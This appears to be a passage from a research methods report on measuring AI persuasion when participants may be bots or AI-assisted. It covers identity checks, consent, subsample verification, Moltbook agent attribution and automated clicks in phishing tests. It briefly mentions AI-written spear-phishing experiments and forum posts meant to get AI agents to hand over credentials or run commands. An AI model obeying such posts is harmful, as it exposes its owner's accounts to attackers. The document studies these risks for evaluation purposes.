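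They advise researchers to run attention checks before random assignment, and the same reasoning applies to checks for AI. A check at that stage may still exclude the wrong people, which narrows the population the result describes, but it treats all groups alike. However, people can pass the check and use a chatbot later. Of the 92 participants flagged in the disclosure study, 79 had suspicious text in their chat messages, which they wrote after assignment.

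An evaluator can reduce this gap by making the early check resemble the real task. For example, everyone could argue with a neutral chatbot for three turns before assignment, in the same window and for the same pay. The evaluator could exclude people who used AI during this check and keep everyone else in the main analysis, whatever they did afterwards. A second analysis would use the later flags and include bounds on how much selective losses could have changed the result.

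Many people in forum experiments never answer, and comparing only those who do can bias the results. Coppock (2019) discusses an experiment in which researchers emailed American election officials under Latino or non-Latino white names. The officials answered 64.8% of the emails from Latino names and 70.5% of the others. The researchers then compared how friendly the replies were, but the name had influenced who replied, so the two sets of officials who replied were no longer alike. An evaluator who studies only the accounts that answered an AI makes the same mistake. It is safer to choose and screen the accounts before assigning them to conditions, and then include every assigned account in the analysis, even those that never respond.

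### What stronger checks can establish

A check may confirm that an account belongs to a real person, that the person is present during the study, or that the person wrote the answers, but few methods confirm all three. Evaluators often refer to "verified humans" without saying which of these they verified.

| Check | Does a person exist? | Is the person present? | Did the person write the answers? | Main cost |
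|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting an account across many studies | Usually | No | No | The evaluator must trust the company |
| Random invitation from an address or voter list | Very likely | No | No | Expense and refusals |
| Identity document | Yes, if genuine | Only with a live match | No | Privacy and exclusion |
| Proof of personhood | Yes, and counted once | No | No | Few people are enrolled |
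| Short video call | Yes, barring a convincing fake | During the call | No | Staff time and refusals |
| Supervised session on the evaluator's computer | Yes | Yes | Nearly always | An artificial setting |
| Data from the forum's operator | Often | Partly | Partly, from typing records | Dependence on the operator |

Vetting across studies takes the least work of these for an evaluator, because a recruitment company does it. Verasight's *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025) describes one company's checks. Panel members need an American mobile number from a paid carrier, and the company compares their details with public records such as the voter file. It also checks their location, limits how many surveys they take, and looks for answers that change implausibly over time. Someone who wanted to run a hundred agents would need a hundred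 such phone numbers and identities.

This account of Verasight's defences comes from the company itself. In an independent comparison by Zhang and colleagues, 8.6% of Verasight's respondents failed at least one test for AI. Some of those failures were probably false alarms or real people using AI, which phone number checks don't prevent.

Long records could nevertheless help reduce AI-assisted answers. A few heavy users made most of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, so a company that identified them could remove much of the problem by excluding them. But each worker appears only once in a single study, and researchers rarely reject such submissions, so the company gets little warning.

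Evaluators can at least ask a company that supplies participants how it verifies them. The task force report by Rothschild and colleagues says that providers should disclose how they verify that participants are human and live where they claim to, along with overall figures on how many surveys participants complete, how long they take and how many drop out. The report doesn't oblige companies to disclose any of this, so an evaluator's main leverage is to buy from one that does.

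#### Choosing people from a list

Opt-in panels let anyone apply, including someone who plans to run agents. In probability sampling, the researcher draws names or addresses at random from a list and invites those people, so an operator with a thousand agents can't volunteer them. Novus' *Reflections from AAPOR 2026* (2026) reports that the pollster Gary Langer argued against opt-in panels at that year's conference of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR). He said that fraudulent people and bots both compromise these panels, and that anyone who wants trustworthy data should avoid them.

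Mailing personal codes to people on a voter list guards well against agents with nobody behind them, but less well against AI assistance, because a voter who receives a code can still paste the questions into a chatbot. Many of those invited will also decline, and those who accept may be unusually interested in politics. A voter list is also of little use for studying the users of one forum, because most of them post under pseudonyms.

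University subject pools also provide participants whose identities are known. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) recruited students for course credit in its first experiment, so participants were unlikely to have used invented identities. The analysis included 123 students, 88 of them women, with a mean age of 21.6. Because they took part online, they could still have taken answers from elsewhere, and the researchers excluded one student who admitted consulting outside sources.

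#### Seeing the participant

*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) gives the interview script for a remote study of how people use AI agents. The interviewer began by asking each participant to appear on video. Once the interviewer had seen a person, the participant turned the camera off, shared their screen, and opened a page that displayed the country of their internet connection. The check is quick and would expose most unattended agents, but the interviewer could not see who was at the keyboard once the camera was off.

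Longer supervision closes this gap but takes more staff time. A two-minute video check of each persuadee in Hackenburg's experiments would have taken staff about 230 hours, and watching each one for 15 minutes would have taken more than 1,700. The most secure arrangement is an in-person session on the evaluator's computer, with phones put away. This can show that people wrote their own answers, but the study then takes place in a laboratory rather than in the field.

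#### Identity documents and proof of personhood

A passport or driving licence is good evidence that a person exists. Matching the document to a live image is also evidence that the person was present at that moment, but they can hand over to an AI agent a minute later. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), a paper on identifying AI agents on the web, points out more generally that logging in verifies control of an account, and that automated programs can use valid credentials too.

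Identity checks also collect more than an evaluator needs. A persuasion study may hold someone's views on immigration or abortion, and storing those views with a copy of their passport could do serious harm if the data leaked. Some people will refuse for that reason, and they may be warier of persuasion than those who agree. Others will find the process hard to complete. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026) uses interviews with 13 people to study the barriers that blind and low-vision people face when they verify their identity for government services.

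Proof of personhood aims to show that an account belongs to a real and distinct human, ideally without revealing who. *Clear Human Web* (2026) compares several designs. In one, a private operator's device scans a person's iris at enrolment. The person can later give a website a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that they are enrolled and reveals nothing else about them. The proof comes with a code that stays the same on one site and differs on others. The site can therefore refuse a second account from the same person, but two sites can't use the codes to track that person between them.

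Personhood credentials would work similarly, with a trusted body issuing at most one to each eligible person. *Clear Human Web* describes them as a concept that has not been deployed. The paper's own proposal lets a site check that someone who holds an identity document vouches for the visiting program, without learning anything else about that person.

For an evaluator, the main benefit of requiring a different human for each account is that one operator could no longer supply 48 supposedly independent forum posters. But a person can lend out a credential or let an agent use it, and someone who vouches for a program isn't writing its messages. If only a few of a forum's users have enrolled, a study restricted to them may also describe an unusual group.

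#### Working with the platform

The company that runs a forum can see login histories, devices and perhaps typing patterns, which an outside evaluator cannot. It could classify the accounts in a study as human or automated and return only totals for each condition, so that the evaluator never handles personal records. It could also ask a random sample of accounts to confirm that a person is using them. Reddit's current checks instead target accounts that already look suspicious.

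Cooperating with a platform makes researchers less independent. The platform may not want to publish a high rate of automation, and it can refuse access to researchers whose questions it dislikes. An agreement made before the study can help if it fixes the method and guarantees publication whatever the result. According to Research World's *Why The ICC/Esomar Code Will Matter More Than Ever In 2026*, the market research industry's international code now makes clients, researchers, platforms and subcontractors each responsible for their own part of a study.

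### Consent and covert experiments

Nearly every check tells the counterpart that a study is under way, and the disclosure experiment suggests that the wording matters. Telling people they were talking to an AI changed the AI's effect by no more than about two points in either direction, but telling them it was trying to change their minds halved the effect. Almost everyone in that study had recognised the chatbot as an AI even without a label, so a label might matter more on a forum, where users expect to meet people.

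To measure how well an AI persuades people who don't suspect they're dealing with one, an evaluator therefore can't explain everything at the start. Yet hiding the whole study is hard to defend. AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) treats participation as voluntary except where law or regulation specifies otherwise, and tells researchers not to harm or "unnecessarily mislead" participants. Users in the Zurich experiment on r/ChangeMyView couldn't choose whether to take part.

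The Code allows partial disclosure. If some information could bias the answers, researchers may say that they can't reveal it, but they may not make false claims about the study's purpose or sponsor. In their task force report, Rothschild and colleagues accept that studies of whether people can recognise AI may sometimes wait until a debriefing to disclose the AI, provided that the risks are minimal, the researchers don't deceive anyone about material harms, and they document the reason for the delay.

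Jones and colleagues' approach fits these rules. Their consent form said that the study required some deception and promised a full explanation at the end. An evaluator could adapt this to a forum by recruiting users well in advance, verifying that they are human, and asking whether an AI may approach them at an unannounced time in the next three months. Many would have stopped watching for the AI by the time it approached them.

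That design would still miss people who refuse to join, and some volunteers would remain suspicious for all three months. Other users in the same discussions would not have consented, so the evaluator would need permission from the moderators and a plan for telling everyone afterwards.

### Verifying a random subsample

An evaluator who can't verify everyone can verify a random part of the sample. The choice has to be random because checking only suspicious accounts reveals little about the ones that look normal. Survey research has a precedent for this, as AAPOR lists recontacting people to confirm an interview or an identity among the checks that researchers should describe.

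Suppose an evaluator tells all 2,000 persuadees at the start that staff may invite them to a short paid video call. Everyone then takes part under the same expectation, which may itself discourage cheating. After the final ratings are in, a computer picks 200 persuadees. On the call, a staff member confirms that a person is there and asks what the conversation was about and which argument was strongest. Someone who let an agent handle the conversation will probably struggle to answer, although an honest person with a poor memory may too.

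The evaluator can use the calls in two ways. The more direct is to compare the persuasive effect among verified people with the effect in the whole sample, but this needs many calls. In the disclosure study, participants' final ratings varied by about 19 points after allowing for their starting views. With that much variation and 100 verified people in each of two groups, the margin of error on the effect is about 5.4 points either way. Reducing it to two points would take more than 700 verified people per group.

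The calls are more efficient for estimating how many participants were automated. If all 200 participants appear and prove to be human, the automated share of the whole sample is very probably below 1.5%. Automated persuadees could then have raised the AI's lead by at most about 0.75 points, even if they favoured it by 50 points more than humans did. The evaluator can set this limit without knowing how the automated participants behaved, by choosing a gap large enough to cover any plausible behaviour.

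Some participants will miss the call, and they may be the automated ones. If 150 of the 200 take the call and all are human, the automated share of the 200 could be anywhere from zero to 25%. For missing data, Montgomery and colleagues recommend double sampling, in which researchers take a random sample of the people they failed to reach and try much harder to reach them. The evaluator might pick 20 of the 50 absentees at random, offer them £50 and a choice of times, and reach 18, all of them human. The two still missing represent a tenth of the absentees, or about five of the 200, so the upper limit falls from 25% to about 2.5%, before allowing for sampling error.

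The treatment may also affect who agrees to a call. People who felt manipulated by the AI might refuse, which would make the verified people in the treatment group more persuadable than average. An evaluator should therefore report attendance separately for each condition. Verifying the random subsample before assignment avoids this problem, but those people would then start the conversation having just been reminded that someone is checking on them.

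On a forum, the evaluator could use the debriefing to ask posters to verify that they are human. The Zurich researchers analysed 478 posts, so they could have managed to contact a random 100 posters. Many would no doubt have refused after learning what had happened, but even a partial result would have given readers some idea of how many posters were human.

### What a report should disclose

AAPOR amended its Code in June 2026, partly to address this problem. Under the new text, participants are defined as human beings, and researchers should not use the words "poll" or "survey" for AI-generated data. Researchers must report the number of human responses from each source. They must also describe any screening for bots or fabricated profiles, any recontacts to verify identity, their measures against repeat participation, and all exclusions. They must disclose if they did nothing to ensure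 data quality, or if a supplier withheld details of how it recruited the sample.

The Code is written for opinion research, but most of it suits a persuasion study. Its hardest requirement is the number of human responses, since few evaluators know it. An honest report would separate the participants whom the evaluator verified from those who only passed a screen and those whom nobody checked. For a field evaluation, it should also state:

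- whether the result is meant to describe humans or all accounts on the forum, and whether people who used AI help count as human participants
- who supplied the persuadees, the rival persuaders and the judges, and what the evaluator checked about each
- what AI help the rival persuaders were allowed, and what prevented them from using more
- which detector the evaluator used, on what date, and its error rates on similar people and on named agents
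- how many participants each check flagged in each condition, and whether this happened before or after assignment
- the main result with everyone included, the result without the flagged participants, and the share of automated participants that would overturn it
- how many people the evaluator invited to verify themselves, how many agreed, and how many failed

Openness can conflict with privacy. AAPOR expects researchers to share their data so that others can check it, but also to restrict access to identifying details and destroy them when they are no longer needed for the research. It asks researchers to consider whether readily available AI tools could identify someone from what they release. A transcript of a political argument may reveal a person's job, town and family situation, so removing the name isn't always enough. Hackenburg and colleagues released measures computed from their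 transcripts instead of most of the text. An evaluator who verifies participants could similarly publish only each person's condition and outcome, whether a check took place, and what it found. The videos and identity documents could stay with a third party that deletes them on a fixed date.

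## When automated participants belong in the measurement

Verifying that counterparts are human makes sense if an evaluator wants to know how an AI affects people. But some decisions depend on a different quantity, and removing automated accounts gives the wrong answer for those.

### Three scores for one AI

Suppose an evaluator tests an AI that argues against a parking charge on a town's forum. On a private copy of the forum open only to verified residents, the AI changes the minds of 10% of the people it argues with. On the live forum, 20% of the posters it answers are automated. Only 7% of the human posters there change their minds, because automated replies bury some of the AI's arguments and residents have grown wary of strangers. The automated posters concede 40% of the time, since many of their operators told them to be agreeable. If concessions count as changed minds, the rate across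 all posters is 0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 40%, or 13.6%.

| Estimand | Score | A decision that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on humans with no bots present | 10% | Whether a new model persuades people better than the last one did |
| Influence on humans in a setting that also contains bots | 7% | How far the model could shift residents' opinions on this forum |
| Influence on whatever accounts are present | 13.6% | Whether the forum should let concessions count towards a user's public reputation |

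Deleting the automated posters from the live data would give 7%, not 10%. If automated accounts had instead applauded the AI, its arguments might have looked popular and persuaded more residents than they did in private.

The forum's operator needs the 13.6% because an AI that collects easy concessions from bots gains a reputation that human readers may then trust.

People's reactions to a setting full of bots may also change with time. Yu and colleagues had 20 people keep diaries for a week while using Social.AI, an app on which each user posts to a crowd of AI followers. Some enjoyed the attention at first, but this enjoyment often gave way to a sense of loss and fatigue, which participants blamed on flattery, shallow connections and replies that were all alike. The study did not measure persuasion, and the users knew that their followers were AI. Still, an evaluator who tested influence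 only on the first day could get a result that no longer held by the end of the week.

### Awards from apparent humans and apparent bots

Oda and colleagues ran their awards experiment on Reddit, which contains bots. Between April 2025 and January 2026, they picked recent posts and comments on 12 general-interest forums, all by fairly inexperienced users whose accounts were at least 30 days old. They randomly assigned 2,442 users to nine conditions. In eight, an apparent human or an apparent bot gave the user an award for one of four reasons: logic, empathy, moral integrity or a lottery win. Users in the ninth received nothing. Messages from the apparent human opened with "Hi, Reddit stranger", and those from the apparent bot with "I'm a bot, beep boop".

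No kind of award made recipients more active over the next 12 hours than users who received nothing. Lottery awards from the bot appeared to reduce the activity of recipients, who made fewer contributions (p = 0.027) and wrote fewer words in total (p = 0.009). Recipients were more likely to send a private reply to an apparent human than to a bot. When the sender looked human, praise for logic or moral integrity drew more replies than a lottery win.

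These p-values are uncorrected. The researchers had planned to adjust for the number of comparisons, since a study that makes many of them will find some differences by chance, but they reported unadjusted values after the results surprised them. They compared eight kinds of award with no award, so under the planned method the smallest of the eight p-values would have to be below 0.05 / 8, or 0.00625. It was 0.009. The discouraging effect of the bot's lottery awards therefore needs another experiment before it can be considered established. The preference for replying to humans looks firmer, because so few recipients answered the bot that the researchers could not compare its four messages.

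The experiment varied only the sender's apparent identity. The same automated procedure ran the "human" and the bot accounts, so any difference in their influence comes from what recipients believed about the sender. The design can't show whether a real person would have had more influence than software posing as one.

The researchers also describe no check that the recipients were human, and an AI agent with a month of ordinary activity could have met their criteria. But automated recipients probably don't explain the lack of an effect. If 10% of recipients were automated and ignored their awards, the effect on humans would be only about 11% larger than the measured one. A simpler explanation is that many people never noticed the award.

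To deal with that possibility, the researchers repeated the analysis using only recipients who had replied. Those who had replied to an apparent human's praise for their moral integrity later contributed more than the control group (p = 0.042). But people decide whether to reply after they get the award, so this comparison has the selection problem that Montgomery and colleagues warned about. Someone who replies is evidently still using Reddit, whereas the control group includes people who had logged off for the week.

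### When humans may be steering the agents

Moltbook, a Reddit-style network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. It reverses the usual problem, because an evaluator studying how agents influence one another has to consider that some of the apparent agents may be people. Some researchers accept the platform's description of its participants. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) states that there are no human users in the interaction loop, and De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) still described the network as exclusively populated by AI agents in an October revision of *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*.

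Evidence against this came within days of the launch. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, reports that the site's database was open to anyone. The database listed 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, and people could post as "agents" through a simple web request. The ratio of 88 agents to one owner shows that the agents were far from 1.5 million independent participants. It doesn't show that people wrote the posts, because one person can leave 88 agents running unattended. The site later required agents to solve a CAPTCHA, but *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) notes that people can get past it by hand or with a language model. It also reports a spam campaign that reached about 5,000 posts in one minute.

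In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to separate autonomous agents from steered ones by the timing of their posts. Most agents ran on software that wakes them on a schedule (every four hours or more, according to Li) to read the site and decide whether to post. When a person tells an agent to post immediately, that post breaks the schedule. Li therefore calculated each account's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts divided by the average gap. A value of zero means perfectly even spacing.

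Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% fell in between. The other accounts, 82% of the total, had posted too little to classify.

Li had no reliable labels for the accounts, so Li tested the method on a shutdown. After the security breach, the site went offline and reset every agent's login. In the first six hours after it returned, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, which Li reads as human operators coming back first. Yet the share of autonomous accounts rose to 47.9% over the first few days after the restart, which Li attributes to scheduled agents resuming before human-operated ones because they needed no manual reconfiguration. The two explanations contradict each other, and Li writes elsewhere that owners had to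 log all the agents back in.

Li's method can also fail to recognize autonomous agents. Suppose an agent that nobody steers wakes every four hours and posts with a probability of 0.5 each time. Its coefficient is √(1 − 0.5), or about 0.71, so the method would leave it unclassified. It would count as autonomous only if that probability were above 0.75. An unsteered agent that posted every four hours for one week and every half hour for the next would have a coefficient of about 1.24 and count as human-influenced.

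Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, found irregular timing among accounts that no person could have been operating by hand. Of the 100 most active accounts still running at the end of a 40-day period, 99 had irregular timing. The median gap between actions was under four minutes for these accounts and 0.012 seconds for the busiest. The accounts acted in rapid bursts and then fell silent, as scripts do. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted comments as well as posts, while Li left comments out because agents can make them in reaction to others, so the finding doesn't directly refute Li. But it shows that irregular timing is poor evidence that a person is operating an account.

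*When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) gives a much lower estimate, that people steered about 15–20% of active posters to some degree over roughly the same two weeks. The estimate relies on posting patterns and owners' profile disclosures, so it would miss people who did not disclose their involvement. The analysis also excluded spam, which made up 58% of the raw posts. Neither this estimate nor Li's 54.8% has been checked against accounts whose operators are known. A researcher could do that by registering some agents, steering half of them and seeing which ones each method identifies as steered.

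This is difficult partly because "autonomous" has no agreed meaning here. An owner writes a file that sets an agent's personality, beliefs and posting rules, and the agent posts for weeks without further instructions. Whether a human influenced its hundredth post depends on whether writing the file counts as influence.

How much it matters who wrote a post depends on the claim being made. 10a Labs classified 18.3% of 228,684 posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious, and argues that the risk to agents reading them is the same whoever wrote them. That argument holds for a study of what agents encounter, but not for the claim, suggested by news coverage of Moltbook, that agents founded a religion on their own. Li traced the religion's first post to an account with irregular timing, which at most suggests human involvement, given the problems with the method. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent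 Community* (2026) handles the uncertainty well. The accounts had not been confirmed as non-human, so the paper limits its conclusions to text that looked agent-like and makes no claim about who produced it.

### Clicks that nobody made

Software can also produce an outcome without holding an account or taking part in a conversation. In a phishing test, the evaluator sends a deceptive email and counts how many recipients click its link. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) used this outcome to test AI-written emails on people. But a spam filter may open the link to check whether it is dangerous. *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company* (2023) warns that the results can then show a click for someone who opened the email but ignored the link.

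Researchers try to correct for automated opens and clicks by looking at where each one came from. For *What You See is Not What You Get* (2023), Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues worked with an organisation that sent a simulated phishing email to 12,639 staff addresses. Some of the recorded opens and clicks happened before the email reached an inbox, and services such as Gmail and Apple Mail also fetch content through their own servers. The researchers looked up which company ran the network behind each event and discarded events from email providers and hosting companies. This correction can remove a real click by someone whose connection runs through a hosting company, and it can miss a scanner on the employer's own network.

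Few figures exist for how many clicks come from software. An old one comes from *Generative Models for Spear Phishing Posts on Social Media* (2018), which tested 90 machine-written Twitter posts with links. Every link received a visit, so a raw count would have put the success rate at 100%. The researchers attributed 30% of the visits to humans because they came through Twitter's own website, and judged from the visitors' countries that another 36% were unlikely to be bots. The remaining third or so showed no sign of a human. The proportion could be very different for workplace email, where each employer chooses its own filters.

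If scanners open the links in a share s of emails, whatever the recipient does, then

observed click rate = s + (1 − s) × human click rate

Suppose people click links in 10% of emails written by an AI and 10% of those written by a person. An email filter flags the AI's emails as suspicious more often, and opens the links in 20% of them, against 5% of the others. The observed click rates are 28% and 14.5%, so the AI looks almost twice as deceptive because its emails triggered the filter more often. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, since it balances the recipients but not how software treats each email.

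An evaluator can measure s by sending both kinds of email to working mailboxes that nobody reads, where every click must come from software. The evaluator can also guard against automated clicks by measuring an outcome that takes more than opening a page. In the 2024 spear-phishing study, researchers asked people who clicked to explain why in their own words, and an ordinary link scanner would not write an explanation.

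A scanner has no opinion to change and no password to give away, so its clicks don't belong in any measure of influence. An AI assistant that manages someone's email can belong in the measurement, because if a deceptive message gets it to hand over its owner's password, the owner suffers the loss even though no human was deceived. Such messages already exist. Some of the 3,378 Moltbook posts that 10a Labs classified as malicious were attempts to obtain agents' credentials or get agents to run commands. A security team that wants to know how many accounts an attacker could take over should count the assistants along with the people.

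### If the mixture changes

The main objection to measuring influence in a mixed setting is that the result may go out of date. On Moltbook, the share of accounts that Li's method classed as autonomous rose from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% just after it, a fivefold change within days, whatever the method was detecting. Four accounts that had written 32% of the comments in Li's early data then almost stopped commenting, and their share fell to 0.5%.

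The mix of known bots on Reddit has been steadier. Sun and colleagues found that the proportion of each type changed little even as the total number of bots rose and fell. The amount that each type posted was much less stable, and one bot that supplied information about anime caused most of a spike in entertainment bots' activity in May 2018. An AI on a forum encounters the accounts that are active that week, so a stable mix of bot types gives an evaluator only limited reassurance.

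One reply to the objection is that evaluators can report the effect on each type of counterpart separately, so that others can reweight the results for a different mix of accounts. On the town forum, the AI persuaded 7% of human posters and 40% of automated ones. If automated accounts grew to 40% of posters and both rates stayed the same, the overall rate would be 0.6 × 7% + 0.4 × 40%, or 20.2%. Readers could not calculate this from the original overall rate of 13.6% alone.

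Reweighting also carries over any errors in the original rates. If a quarter of the posters labelled automated were really human, the measured rate for that group would be about 32% instead of 40%. Small groups make the estimate less precise. A rate of 40% among 100 automated posters has a margin of error of about ten points, which adds about four points of uncertainty to the estimate for a forum where 40% of posters are automated.

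A more serious limit is that people may respond differently when more bots are around them. Suppose that with 40% automation only 4% of the human posters change their minds. The rate across all accounts would be 18.4%, not far from the reweighted 20.2%. But reweighting would still put the rate among humans at 7%, nearly twice the true figure. Reweighting is therefore better at predicting influence on all accounts than on humans alone when the share of bots changes. To predict influence on humans, an evaluator would have to measure verified humans at several levels of automation, for instance in discussion groups where none, a fifth or two fifths of the members are bots and the participants have agreed to take part on those terms.

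Automated accounts can also change their behaviour suddenly. Moltbook's agents regularly fetch a checklist from the site and carry it out. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents ignored the advice to upvote good posts until the site added upvoting to the checklist as an explicit step. An evaluator who used agents' upvotes as an outcome could have got different results before and after that edit, even with the same agents and arguments. The researchers also found that 91.4% of authors never commented in their own threads, so a persuader could not have won a concession from those authors there.

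Human behaviour changes too, for reasons that may have nothing to do with bots. An earlier Reddit experiment found that awards made people contribute more, but Oda and colleagues did not find this effect. They point out that the earlier awards were anonymous, that Reddit had since replaced its award system, and that halfway through their study it changed how it notified recipients. They also speculate that the spread of AI agents has made users more cynical. Evaluators who publish rates by type should therefore date them and say how the site worked at the time. Repeating the test every few months on a small verified sample would show when the old rates no longer apply.
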